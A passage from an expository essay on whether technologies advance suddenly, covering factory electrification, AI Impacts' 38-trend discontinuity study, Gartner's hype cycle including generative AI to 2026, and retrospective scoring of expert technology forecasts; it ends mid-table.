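Even if every American factory had gone from no benefit to the full benefit between 1919 and 1929, a 10 percent gain per mill would have raised national output per hour by only 10 percent, far less than the actual rise of 72 percent. Damron found a larger gain, about 25 percent, among North Carolina factories in other industries that could be followed from 1915 to 1920, but that would still leave most of the surge unexplained. This calculation is rough and may understate the effect, because Damron expects new factories to have gained more than converted ones, and a comparison between factories misses any gain that all of them shared.

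Economists who work from national totals credit electricity with more. Damron cites estimates, including David's, that electricity accounted for a quarter to a half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity from 1919 to 1929.

David and Wright call a narrowly technological explanation "inadequate," although David had done more than anyone to popularize the one based on electrification. They point to a change in the labor market. More than a million European immigrants a year arrived in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws cut off the flow. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. Henry Ford's moving assembly methods were also spreading, and his Highland Park plant used them with both group and unit drive.

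Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, and the exception, transportation equipment, had already done unusually well in the previous decade. That suggests a common cause, but it doesn't show whether the cause was electricity or high wages, since both affected nearly every industry. Output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more, which is somewhat better evidence for electricity. David and Wright think the causes strengthened one another, since electrified plants were easier to disrupt and so gave employers a reason to pay for reliable workers. If so, no precise percentage of the surge can be attributed to electricity alone.

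Britain adopted the same motors under different conditions, and its productivity surge was much weaker than the American one. Manufacturing productivity growth there rose from 0.6 percent a year before World War I to 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, and the capital needed per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group.

### No fixed length for the lag

The American case shows that many years can pass between a technology's first use and its main effect on productivity. Here the delay came from the lack of cheap power, the value of existing plants and the need to redesign both machines and buildings. Its length depends on where one starts counting. The surge began about 36 years after the first factory motor, but only ten years after motors came to supply a quarter of factory power. For industries that used a lot of power and were near a hydroelectric plant, the delay was less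 than ten years from the arrival of electricity. The average formative phase of energy technologies can't be used to choose among these starting points, because it measures the wait for adoption and not for productivity gains.

The lag also differed between countries. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japanese cotton spinners were using electric power by 1903, and by 1930 electrification was more complete in Japan than in the United States. David and Wright's explanation is that a latecomer can copy a finished system and avoid the pioneer's mistakes.

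From 1899 to 1914, the share of factory power capacity in motors that drove machinery on the factory floor grew by 26.2 percent a year. From 1979 to 1997, computers' share of the services of all business equipment grew by an estimated 26.4 percent a year. David used the match to answer critics who said computers were spreading too fast for the comparison to be useful. But he did not treat the American episode as a timetable, and he warned that such statistical resemblances are more likely than not to be coincidences.

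## A search for sudden jumps in 38 technology trends

Hybrid corn and electric motors are evidence about adoption and productivity, but the jump claim is about performance. Testing it requires long records of how fast, large or powerful the best example of something was in each year. The fullest collection of such records is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. People from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, founded AI Impacts. They wanted to know whether AI was likely to leap to human-level ability, and hoped older technologies would provide a baseline.

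### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. Many came from readers, friends and people on Facebook and Quora, and the team found others by searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. AI Impacts also offered bounties for strong examples, ranging from $50 to $500 according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. For each case they pursued, the researchers chose something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could gin in a day, and looked for historical data.

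AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation with an invented example. A quantity was at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. It is now at 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only 5 years have passed, so the researchers call this a 95-year discontinuity. They counted discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large. Because many old records are patchy, a researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear break from an established trend, and called it robust if so.

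One rule makes the test stricter than the everyday idea of slow progress followed by a surge. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero, because the technology has only caught up with its trend. Another rule makes jumps easier to find. After one surprising record, the researchers keep the old, slow trend and start a faster trend only at the third point, so two quick advances in a row can both count as jumps.

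### Ten clear jumps

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years. Twelve had a robust discontinuity of more than a hundred years, and ten events caused all of these. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
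| *Great Eastern* steamship | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
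| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The George Washington Bridge is the simplest case. In *Description vs simulated prediction*, Korzekwa (2020) calculates that the longest suspension span grew from 176 meters in 1826 to 564 meters in 1929, or 3.8 meters a year. Two years later, the bridge beat the record by more than 500 meters, an increase that would have taken over a century at that pace.

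Large robust jumps made up 14 percent of the total progress in an average trend, so even in this collection most progress came in other ways. Some famous breakthroughs produced no discontinuity of more than ten years:

- The chess rating of the best program rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that Grace remarks on a single point, in 2008, that was four years ahead of trend.
- AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of earlier progress. But the contest had started in 2010, so the "trend" was two years long, and this is weak evidence either way.
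- US deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin was in wide use. Penicillin doesn't seem to have cured many more of the patients who completed treatment than the previous drug did, though it was much less unpleasant to take.
- Telecommunications capacity, measured as bandwidth times distance, grew steadily from 1840 to 2015.

Chess and image recognition were the only AI trends in the collection, and both records end before AI's recent advances in mathematics, which a later section covers.

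The telecommunications result is odd next to the table, where two telegraph cables each count as more than a thousand years of progress, but the researchers measured different things. The first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a message of 140 characters, this was far faster than a ship, which took over a week, but the ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable therefore put short messages two thousand years ahead of trend without speeding up long ones.

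### Why these measures leapt

Nuclear weapons and ceramic superconductors used physical effects that engineers had not exploited before. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, kilogram for kilogram, to about twice as powerful. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump mainly to the enormous gap between the energy in nuclear and chemical reactions, though people often credit the chain reaction, which needs a minimum mass of material and so cannot start small. The exact size of the jump is uncertain, but it exceeds three thousand years of progress at the earlier rate under every trend line the researchers tried.

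The Manhattan Project also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before, and that spending might explain the jump. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* raises the possibility that the United States instead spent so much because it could already see how large the gain would be. Physicists mostly began to think such weapons plausible around 1939.

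Early nuclear weapons do not appear to have brought a jump in explosive power per dollar, though. In 2014 dollars, they cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with development costs included, compared with roughly $10,500 for a ton of TNT. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb.

Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. From 1911 to 1986, the highest known superconducting temperature rose slowly from about 4 kelvin to a little under 30, and physicists thought the leading theory ruled out anything much higher. In 1986 two researchers tried a ceramic instead of a metal alloy and found superconduction at 35 kelvin, and within a year another ceramic had reached 93. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the jump from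 35 to 93 kelvin was equal to about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year.

Thresholds explain the transatlantic jumps better than new physics does. The Wright brothers' 1903 airplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of ships, too small a lead to count as a sudden jump. But it could only fly short hops, and aircraft speed didn't affect the transatlantic record until range reached about 1,600 miles. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in 1919, the record reflected sixteen years of improvement in aircraft speed all at once. They averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

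Aircraft speed records support this explanation. Between 1903 and 1976 they contained only one discontinuity of more than ten years, a 19-year one in 1956. Planes got faster fairly smoothly, and the leap came from counting them only once they could cross an ocean.

The missile is a purer case of the same thing. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on the speed it reaches at the start. To cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic, it must travel at about 7,000 knots, and the fastest planes of the mid-1950s were far slower. Any missile that made the crossing would therefore beat the record by a huge margin. Grace points out that somebody following rocket speeds could have forecast this jump in the transatlantic record, because rockets were improving faster than planes and the required speed was known.

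The *Great Eastern* was the product of ambition or bad business judgment. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the ship to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refueling, and it had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. There were never enough passengers for the route. Its first American voyage took in $120,000, while the owners had expected $700,000. After years of losses, they sold it in 1864 to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable. The Paris Gun was also exceptional in only one respect. It could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but the shells were small and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a city, because the German army wanted it to frighten Parisians. Perhaps such guns had been feasible for years and nobody had thought them worth building.

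So a jump in one quality may mean only that somebody was willing to sacrifice the others for it. The totals fit this idea. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as "product features," such as the size of a ship, which are desirable but not the main point. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for the other 22 trends. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* proposes that people work hard on the measures they care about most and find many small improvements, which keeps progress smooth. The speed record for Atlantic liners supports this explanation. Shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service, and the record had only one discontinuity, of ten years, between 1841 and 1909. Only three trends measured anything close to overall value. None of them jumped, but they were also the hardest to measure.

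### How the trend line decides the answer

All of these sizes depend on what the researchers thought would have happened otherwise. Ship size is the clearest illustration. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the British navy's largest warships. If warship tonnage was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern*, at 22,990 tons, was 416 years early. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) found that a hyperbola fits the warships well too:

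tonnage = (1 / (c · year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. Because c is negative, c · year + d falls to zero in about 1869, when the formula gives a ship of infinite size. On this curve, tonnage doubles whenever the time left before 1869 falls to an eighth of what it was. In 1852 the largest warship was 3,759 tons and 17 years remained. A ship six times as large should appear only when the remaining time has shrunk more than two-hundredfold, to about a month. The *Great Eastern* was therefore 11 years early, the most that a ship of any size launched in 1858 could be.

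The choice also changes the result for the warships. Their tonnage had eleven discontinuities of more than ten years with the usual mix of a straight line and an exponential, but none with the hyperbola.

The hyperbola eventually failed, since it predicted infinitely large ships, and the exponential also did badly. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, found that no ship was longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899. By that standard it was 41 years early, which is a tenth of one curve's estimate and four times the other's. But a forecaster in 1857 could not have known this, and would have had to choose a curve using only the old records.

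Sempere also collected records for the fastest trip around the world, where the size of a jump depends on whether time saved is counted in hours or in proportions. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit took 108 minutes and beat the previous record by 31 hours. Records had been falling by 6.1 hours a year, so the orbit was about one year ahead of a linear trend. It was 27.5 years ahead of a trend measured in halvings of travel time. The linear trend makes little sense over longer periods because it eventually predicts negative travel times, but that is easier to see in hindsight.

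Slow earlier progress also makes a jump look bigger, because a discontinuity is the size of the improvement divided by the earlier rate, minus the years that passed. The 58-kelvin advance in superconductors counts as 140 years of progress at the old rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, but it would count as about ten at the rate that followed, 5.7 kelvin a year. The most extreme example is Columbus's second voyage, which crossed the Atlantic faster than the first and was 1,465 years ahead of trend by this measure. AI Impacts attributes the faster crossing to experience, chance and Columbus knowing where he was going, and leaves it off the list of clear jumps. Part of the reason the trends in this collection look slow and then sudden is therefore the way discontinuities are calculated.

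### Faster growth without a clear jump

Some technologies changed how fast a measure grew without pushing it far above its trend in any one step. After Johannes Gutenberg introduced the printing press in Europe, around 1439, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*. Output grows about fivefold in a century at the new rate, compared with about twofold at the old one.

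The data are too sparse to show whether there was also a jump, with one figure per century until 1500 and one per half-century afterward. The calculation gives a 180-year discontinuity in 1500, but it also gives discontinuities of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, before the printing press existed. Book prices in England fell sharply after printing, but they had fallen about as sharply a century earlier, possibly because paper had replaced parchment. The price estimates before 1450 rest on 32 quotes.

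Land speed records are better documented. They rose by 1.8 miles an hour each year before jet-propelled vehicles arrived and by 164 miles an hour each year afterward. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* treated all the records as one linear trend and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Splitting the history into several trends produces four such jumps, the largest equal to 25 years of progress.

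Grace found a fairly sharp change in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, robust or not. If that pattern holds up, more fast progress may follow a jump, though Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking. The fast period may also be short. Superconductors passed 130 kelvin in 1993, six years after the big jump, but the record for materials that need no extreme pressure then stood for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*.

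### How common jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, jumped at some point. AI Impacts describes this figure as something like an upper bound for technology in general, because its researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. It isn't a strict upper bound, because they examined some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. They also expect many small errors in the data. Grace would not be surprised if the list of ten events changed by one or two, but would be surprised if it changed by more than three.

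Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) tried to reduce this selection effect by using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the 50 (24 percent) had a big discontinuity. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, about 8 percent of technologies would have a large, robust jump at some time. The sample is fairer, but the measurement is much looser because it relies on one person's reading of mostly Wikipedia articles. The list also leaves out most failed technologies, since it includes only those that editors found worth listing.

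A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the two studies shared eight technologies. Sempere had called seven of them plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of those seven as large and robust. That is 43 percent, close to Sempere's guess of a third. The team member also pointed out that some entries on the list, such as robotics, are whole fields. A field includes many technologies, any of which could jump, so the rate for a single technology should be lower. Sempere checked and found big jumps in 24 percent of both the broad and the narrow entries, but 50 entries are too few to settle the question.

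Another commenter argued that with enough archival work one can find a smooth curve behind any development, including the Industrial Revolution, and that it is more useful to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond. The commenter gave the example of Japan under the shoguns, where progress in ships hardly looked gradual. Sempere answered that the study was not a search for smooth curves. It counted wartime radar as a discontinuity, even though engineers had improved it in steps, because the steps came so fast. The objection still limits what a count of jumps can be used for, because a technology's effects don't always match the size of its jump. For example, the *Great Eastern* made a jump equal to centuries of earlier progress but changed little, and penicillin mattered a great deal without any measured jump.

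The commenters also disagreed about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Sempere thought it might have been a discontinuity. Others replied that it followed the existing trend in accuracy, and that if a company gets a better result by spending more on a known recipe, any jump is in the spending. One calculated that a secret American effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have cost about $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much as the AI projects of that time. Because AI computing was growing so quickly, this would have put the effort slightly less than four years ahead of trend, which is not even a moderate discontinuity under AI Impacts' definition. If a measure doubles every year, a ten-year discontinuity requires a thousandfold improvement at once, so AI could change very quickly without ever producing one.

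## Gartner's hype cycle checked against outcomes

Gartner, a company that advises businesses about technology, publishes the best-known picture of the slow-then-sudden pattern. In its hype cycle, expectations for a new technology shoot up, collapse, and then climb back to a moderate level as people learn what the technology is good for. The curve is closely related to Amara's law but easier to test, because Gartner has published yearly charts of named technologies for about three decades, and anyone can look up what became of each one.

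### The curve and how Gartner places technologies on it

Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the hype cycle in 1995. According to the cryptocurrency critic David Gerard, she adapted it from a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick's graph showed publicity for a technology peaking well before the technology became useful to a company's computer department. The article was meant to help readers tell which technologies would flourish and which would fail, so Fosdick did not assume that the publicized ones would succeed. Fenn later said of the cycle, "It was really an observation we were seeing with technology" (Marketoonist, *metaverse hype cycle*, 2022).

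The fullest account of the model is a guide for Gartner's clients by Linden and Fenn (2003), *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*.

| Stage | What happens | Share of the target audience using it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release draws attention, usually before any usable product exists | none |
| Peak of inflated expectations | The press is excited, and the first products are expensive and hard to use | almost none |
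| Trough of disillusionment | Trials fail publicly, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or go under | under 5% |
| Slope of enlightenment | Better products appear, and companies learn where the technology works | rises from under 5% toward 30% |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption begins | about 30% and rising |

Linden and Fenn wrote that a normal technology takes five to eight years to complete the hype cycle, and that a "long-fuse" technology such as email takes one or two decades.

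Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus and without a formula, so outsiders can't recompute a placement. At first they go mainly by hype, and later they give more weight to performance and adoption. The height of the curve therefore means press excitement on the left and something closer to real use on the right. A technology can also be in two places at once. In 2003, speech recognition was on the slope for call centers and in the trough for desktop computers.

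Technologies can even move backward on the hype cycle. THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reported that Gartner had cloud AI services on the slope of enlightenment in 2023 and in the trough a year later. Gartner explained that many new services built on generative AI had come to market and that customers were having trouble with their reliability, capacity and cost. That is sensible to tell customers, but it means the label had come to cover different products.

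The model's prediction for a technology in the trough is less definite than its chart suggests. Linden and Fenn called the pattern of excitement and disillusionment "inevitable" for most technologies, but they did not say the same of recovery. Yet the line on the chart always turns up again after the trough, and they expected technology planners to recommend a fresh look at that stage because solid products would be emerging.

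### What became of the technologies on the charts

In 2016, Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, compared about twenty years of the annual charts with what had happened since. His firm's summary, Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, says the predictions held up "Not that well." Many of the technologies died, according to *Worth Reading* (2020), a blog post that lists some of his findings. Others progressed unnoticed, and some important ones attracted no notice even as they were becoming mainstream. Mullany concluded, as quoted by Gerard, that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle." He thought people believe in it because they remember the successes and unconsciously improve their memory of past predictions.

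The Economist extended Mullany's work in August 2024. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the full cycle, from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough do not recover. If both estimates cover the same set of technologies, the four in ten that recover from the trough make up a fifth of the total, so about half of all technologies must enter it. Out of a hundred technologies, about twenty would complete the cycle, thirty would fall into the trough and stay there, and fifty would do something else, such as spreading without a crash or fading quietly.

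These counts are weakened by the difficulty of interpreting a technology's disappearance from a chart. Gartner (2024) chose the 25 entries on its 2024 chart of emerging technologies from more than 2,000 that it profiles each year, so an entry can drop off because something newer took its place. Analytics India Magazine noticed that the Internet of Things and wearable devices, which were sliding toward the trough on the 2015 chart, were missing in 2016. Gartner had put both five to ten years from the mainstream. Smartwatches and connected doorbells are now ordinary products, so counting every disappearance as a failure would misclassify them. Technologies can also first appear partway along the curve. Gerard points out that smartphones entered on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without having been through the peak.

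Academic researchers have not found much support for the model either. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and reported "incongruences." They suggested keeping the idea of hype but looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of a technology's life cycle, not necessarily along Gartner's curve.

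In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared the hype around internet telephone calls, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. They found that the patterns of hype "vary a lot" and that there was no theory to explain why. The three cases are enough to show that hype doesn't follow a single curve, but because they were chosen for their differences, they can't show how common any one pattern is.

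Some evidence does support the hype cycle. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) noted that the cycle had little experimental confirmation and proposed its own theory, which roughly matched publication data on OLEDs, the light-emitting materials used in many screens. Truong (2025), in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, cites a study of 151 emerging technologies in which most went through all five stages before they were widely accepted.

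That result is very hard to reconcile with The Economist's figure of one in five. The source of the data may explain the gap. Gartner places every technology on its chart somewhere along the curve, so a history taken from the charts will show a technology following the curve for as long as Gartner included it. Checking against sales, users or press coverage avoids this circularity.

### Gartner's exceptions

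Gartner accepts that some technologies never recover. In the undated *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a Gartner speaker says that sometimes a technology "hits the trough, it never comes out," and that Gartner regularly assesses whether a technology has become obsolete or been folded into something else. Gerard found a category for such cases, "obsolete before plateau," in Gartner's 2018 guide.

The concession is older than that. Linden and Fenn already listed several exceptions in 2003:

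- "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough and mature in two to four years.
- "Phoenix" technologies go around repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment. Artificial intelligence was one of their examples.
- "Ghost" technologies basically work, but too few people want them. They stay in the trough until they become obsolete or re-emerge.
- "Extinct" technologies lose to a competitor before they reach the plateau.

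Video on demand was on the list of ghosts, but streaming has since made it one of the most common ways to watch television. This outcome is also consistent with the guide, under which ghosts may re-emerge.

With all these exceptions, no outcome could count against the model. A technology that recovers has followed the curve, one that vanishes counts as extinct, one that lingers counts as a ghost, and one that never crashed counts as having been on the fast track. Each description may be accurate, but an analyst can usually choose among them only afterward. A manager deciding whether to stay with a disappointing product probably already knows that people were excited about it and now aren't, which is all that "in the trough" means.

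The trough could still provide a base rate. If The Economist is right, a technology there has roughly a 40 percent chance of recovering. That is probably better than the odds for inventions in general, because Gartner charts only technologies that have already attracted attention. But it is below one half, so disappointment alone is no reason to expect a surge. Gerard criticizes blockchain advocates for saying that their technology was merely in its trough, because at that stage there is no evidence yet that a technology will recover. Following Fosdick, he would look for users who can say from their own experience that the technology works.

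Gartner's label for technologies it expects to become obsolete could serve as a forecast, since analysts can attach it before the outcome is known. Researchers could then test it by comparing how often labeled and unlabeled technologies failed.

### Generative AI from 2024 to 2026

Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, first appeared on Gartner's chart of emerging technologies in 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). In 2023 it was at the top of the peak. Gartner wrote in its June 2024 report on AI that generative AI had passed the peak and in most cases had "yet to deliver its anticipated business value," as quoted in 404 Media's *generative ai hype cycle is hitting trough of disillusionment*.

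By the summer of 2025, generative AI was in the trough. BigDATAwire (2025) attributed the stalled projects partly to companies' data, which only 43 percent of organizations told Gartner was ready for AI. AI agents, programs that take actions toward a goal with little supervision, were now at the peak. Gartner (2025) called them one of the two fastest-advancing technologies on its AI chart.

In 2026 Gartner assessed 30 technologies for a chart devoted to generative AI and put none of them on the plateau, as Hwang wrote in the Korean outlet Digital Today, relaying a May report in The Register. Applications such as coding assistants and document summarizers were on the slope of enlightenment, and more than half of target markets had already adopted the technology. Under the 2003 guide, a technology reaches the plateau at about 30 percent adoption. Either Gartner no longer uses that threshold,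 or it now counts something looser as adoption, such as trying a tool out.

The view that AI is in the trough fits what companies say about their returns. In October, Moore (2026) reported Gartner's finding that only 3 percent of organizations said they had met their goals for productivity and savings from AI. In another survey, Gartner found that 22 percent had either spread AI successfully across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. Agents are at an earlier point. In October, Gartner (2026) reported that 17 percent of organizations had deployed them and more than 60 percent expected to do so within two years. Gartner also expected companies to cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

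The hype cycle fits the use of generative AI much less well than it fits media attention. Juan Pablo Mora-López and two colleagues tested whether generative AI had entered Gartner's "trough of disillusionment" using data on venture capital investment, new companies, website traffic, Google searches and news coverage. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* reports that media attention rose and fell, but generative AI as a whole kept growing strongly. Website traffic did dip between May and September 2023, which the researchers suspect was due to university holidays, but it rose again as companies released better models.

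Website traffic is better evidence than venture capital investment, because people who found the tools useless would presumably stop visiting. Investment reflects investors' hopes, so one would expect it to rise at a peak as well as during a recovery. Truong, who tracked the mood of tweets, says that generative AI follows the hype cycle, but tweets from its first few years can't show whether a plateau comes later.

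Revenue is a harder test than use because the industry has spent so much in advance. In a separate October release, Gartner (2026) calculated that owners of AI data centers would need a total of $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. Sales can grow quickly for years and still fall short of that. A company's customers may be satisfied while its investors are disappointed, and the hype cycle's single curve does not separate the two outcomes.

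The model also rests on the assumption that the technology stays roughly the same while people learn what it can do. Mora-López and colleagues argue that generative AI has departed from the usual path because frequent improvements keep resetting expectations. The chatbots at the peak in 2023 and the coding assistants on the slope in 2026 share a label, but they are different products. If disappointed companies return, some will return because they have learned to use the tools, as the model implies, and others because the tools have become much better, but a curve of expectations doesn't show which reason applies.

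## Lists of expert forecasts scored after the fact

Several researchers have checked old lists of dated forecasts item by item. This tests the claim about forecasting errors more directly than Gartner's charts do, because the charts show how excited people were about a technology, not what they expected it to do by a certain date.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

The 1967 book that Muehlhauser reviewed is *The Year 2000*, by Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to studying the future. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century." In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts grade each prediction. The grades, from best to worst, were "Bingo," "Okay," "Not Yet," "Oops" and "What?", and the top two meant that the prediction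 had come true. About 45 percent of the predictions had an average grade of "Okay" or better.

The graders gave their highest ratings to the predictions about cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their lowest to human hibernation, excavation with nuclear explosives and inexpensive defenses against ballistic missiles. Albright sorted the list into nine fields. About 80 percent of the predictions in computers and communication passed, compared with half or fewer in every other field.

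Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computer components had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper for years, so forecasters could extend those trends. Cheaper components also let more people experiment, and their inventions helped keep the trends going. Albright advises forecasters to look for other technologies with similar trends.

The explanation is plausible, but Albright offered it after seeing which field had scored highest. A stronger test would be to identify the fields with steady trends before looking at the scores. Two later collections do show the same gap between information technology and other fields.

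Muehlhauser infers from two passages that Kahn and Wiener expected nearly all of the hundred innovations to come true. In the first, they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. In the second, they introduced a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five." The highest odds in that range, five to one, equal an 83 percent chance, so they must have thought each of the hundred was more likely than that. But they also said that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, and Muehlhauser found it hard to imagine such confidence in so radical a list. He still gave the two passages more weight.

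### Larger collections and the 30 percent rule

The forecasts in any one book could be unusually good or bad. The US Department of Defense paid a consulting firm, the Tauri Group, to score forecasts from many sources as a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports the results for about 300 of them.

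They counted a forecast as a hit if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date:

|T − F| ≤ 0.3 · (F − M)

Here M is the year someone made the forecast, F is the predicted year and T is the year the event happened. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 is a hit if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports hit rates for these forecasts and has a collection of its own. About 38 to 39 percent of the forecasts with horizons of up to ten years were hits, but only 14 percent of those with longer horizons. Long forecasts did badly even though the rule for a hit allows them a larger error. An event expected in two years must arrive within about seven months of the predicted date, while one expected in thirty years can be nine years off.

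Carie Mullins, one of the researchers, then enlarged the collection. According to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents for the 2012 study and checked 1,055. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend did better than opinions, and short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones. Roughly half of the usable forecasts went unchecked, which may make the results look too good, because events that happen leave more documents than events that don't.

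Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule only to forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, and included population, economics, energy and the environment as well as technology. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Year 2000*. Researchers could check 435 of them, and Mullins dropped twelve of those for extreme errors. The hit rate was about a third at horizons of 10 to 20 years and 37 percent at longer ones.

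The same firm used the same rule in both studies, yet long forecasts succeeded 14 percent of the time in one and about 35 percent in the other. The broader range of subjects can't explain the gap, since 37 percent of the technology forecasts in the 2018 study were hits. The choice of documents probably matters more. If all the forecasts in two NASA reports count as technology forecasts, those reports supplied 34 of the 47 technology hits, and only 21 percent of the other technology forecasts were hits.

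By coincidence, 21 percent is also the score Mullins calculated for random guessing. The 2018 report concludes that every forecasting method beat a guess, but expert panels scored 17 percent. The statistical test checked only whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, and with 58 forecasts from expert panels, a four-point gap was too small to be significant. That result doesn't show that the panels did better than guessing.

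### Military forecasts and Japan's expert surveys

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported much better results for long-range forecasts. They collected 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The sources were a magazine article, a think tank report, a book by a defense analyst, an Army planning project and a war novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

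Forecasts about sensing, communication, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons for targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50. The gap fits Albright's result, although Kott and Perconti called the reasons for it "far from obvious." Fye and colleagues had also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but their data did not explain why.

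The high average is partly due to an easier test. A technology passed if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built and qualified a complete system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. It didn't need wide adoption. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because armies often don't buy a new weapon until they need it. They also left out statements too vague to grade and turned "X is possible if research goes well" into "X will be available," which made those forecasts harder to meet.

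| Collection | Forecasts scored | Horizon | What counted as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 years | Eight experts' average grade of "Okay" or better | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 | up to 10 years; longer | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39%; 14% |
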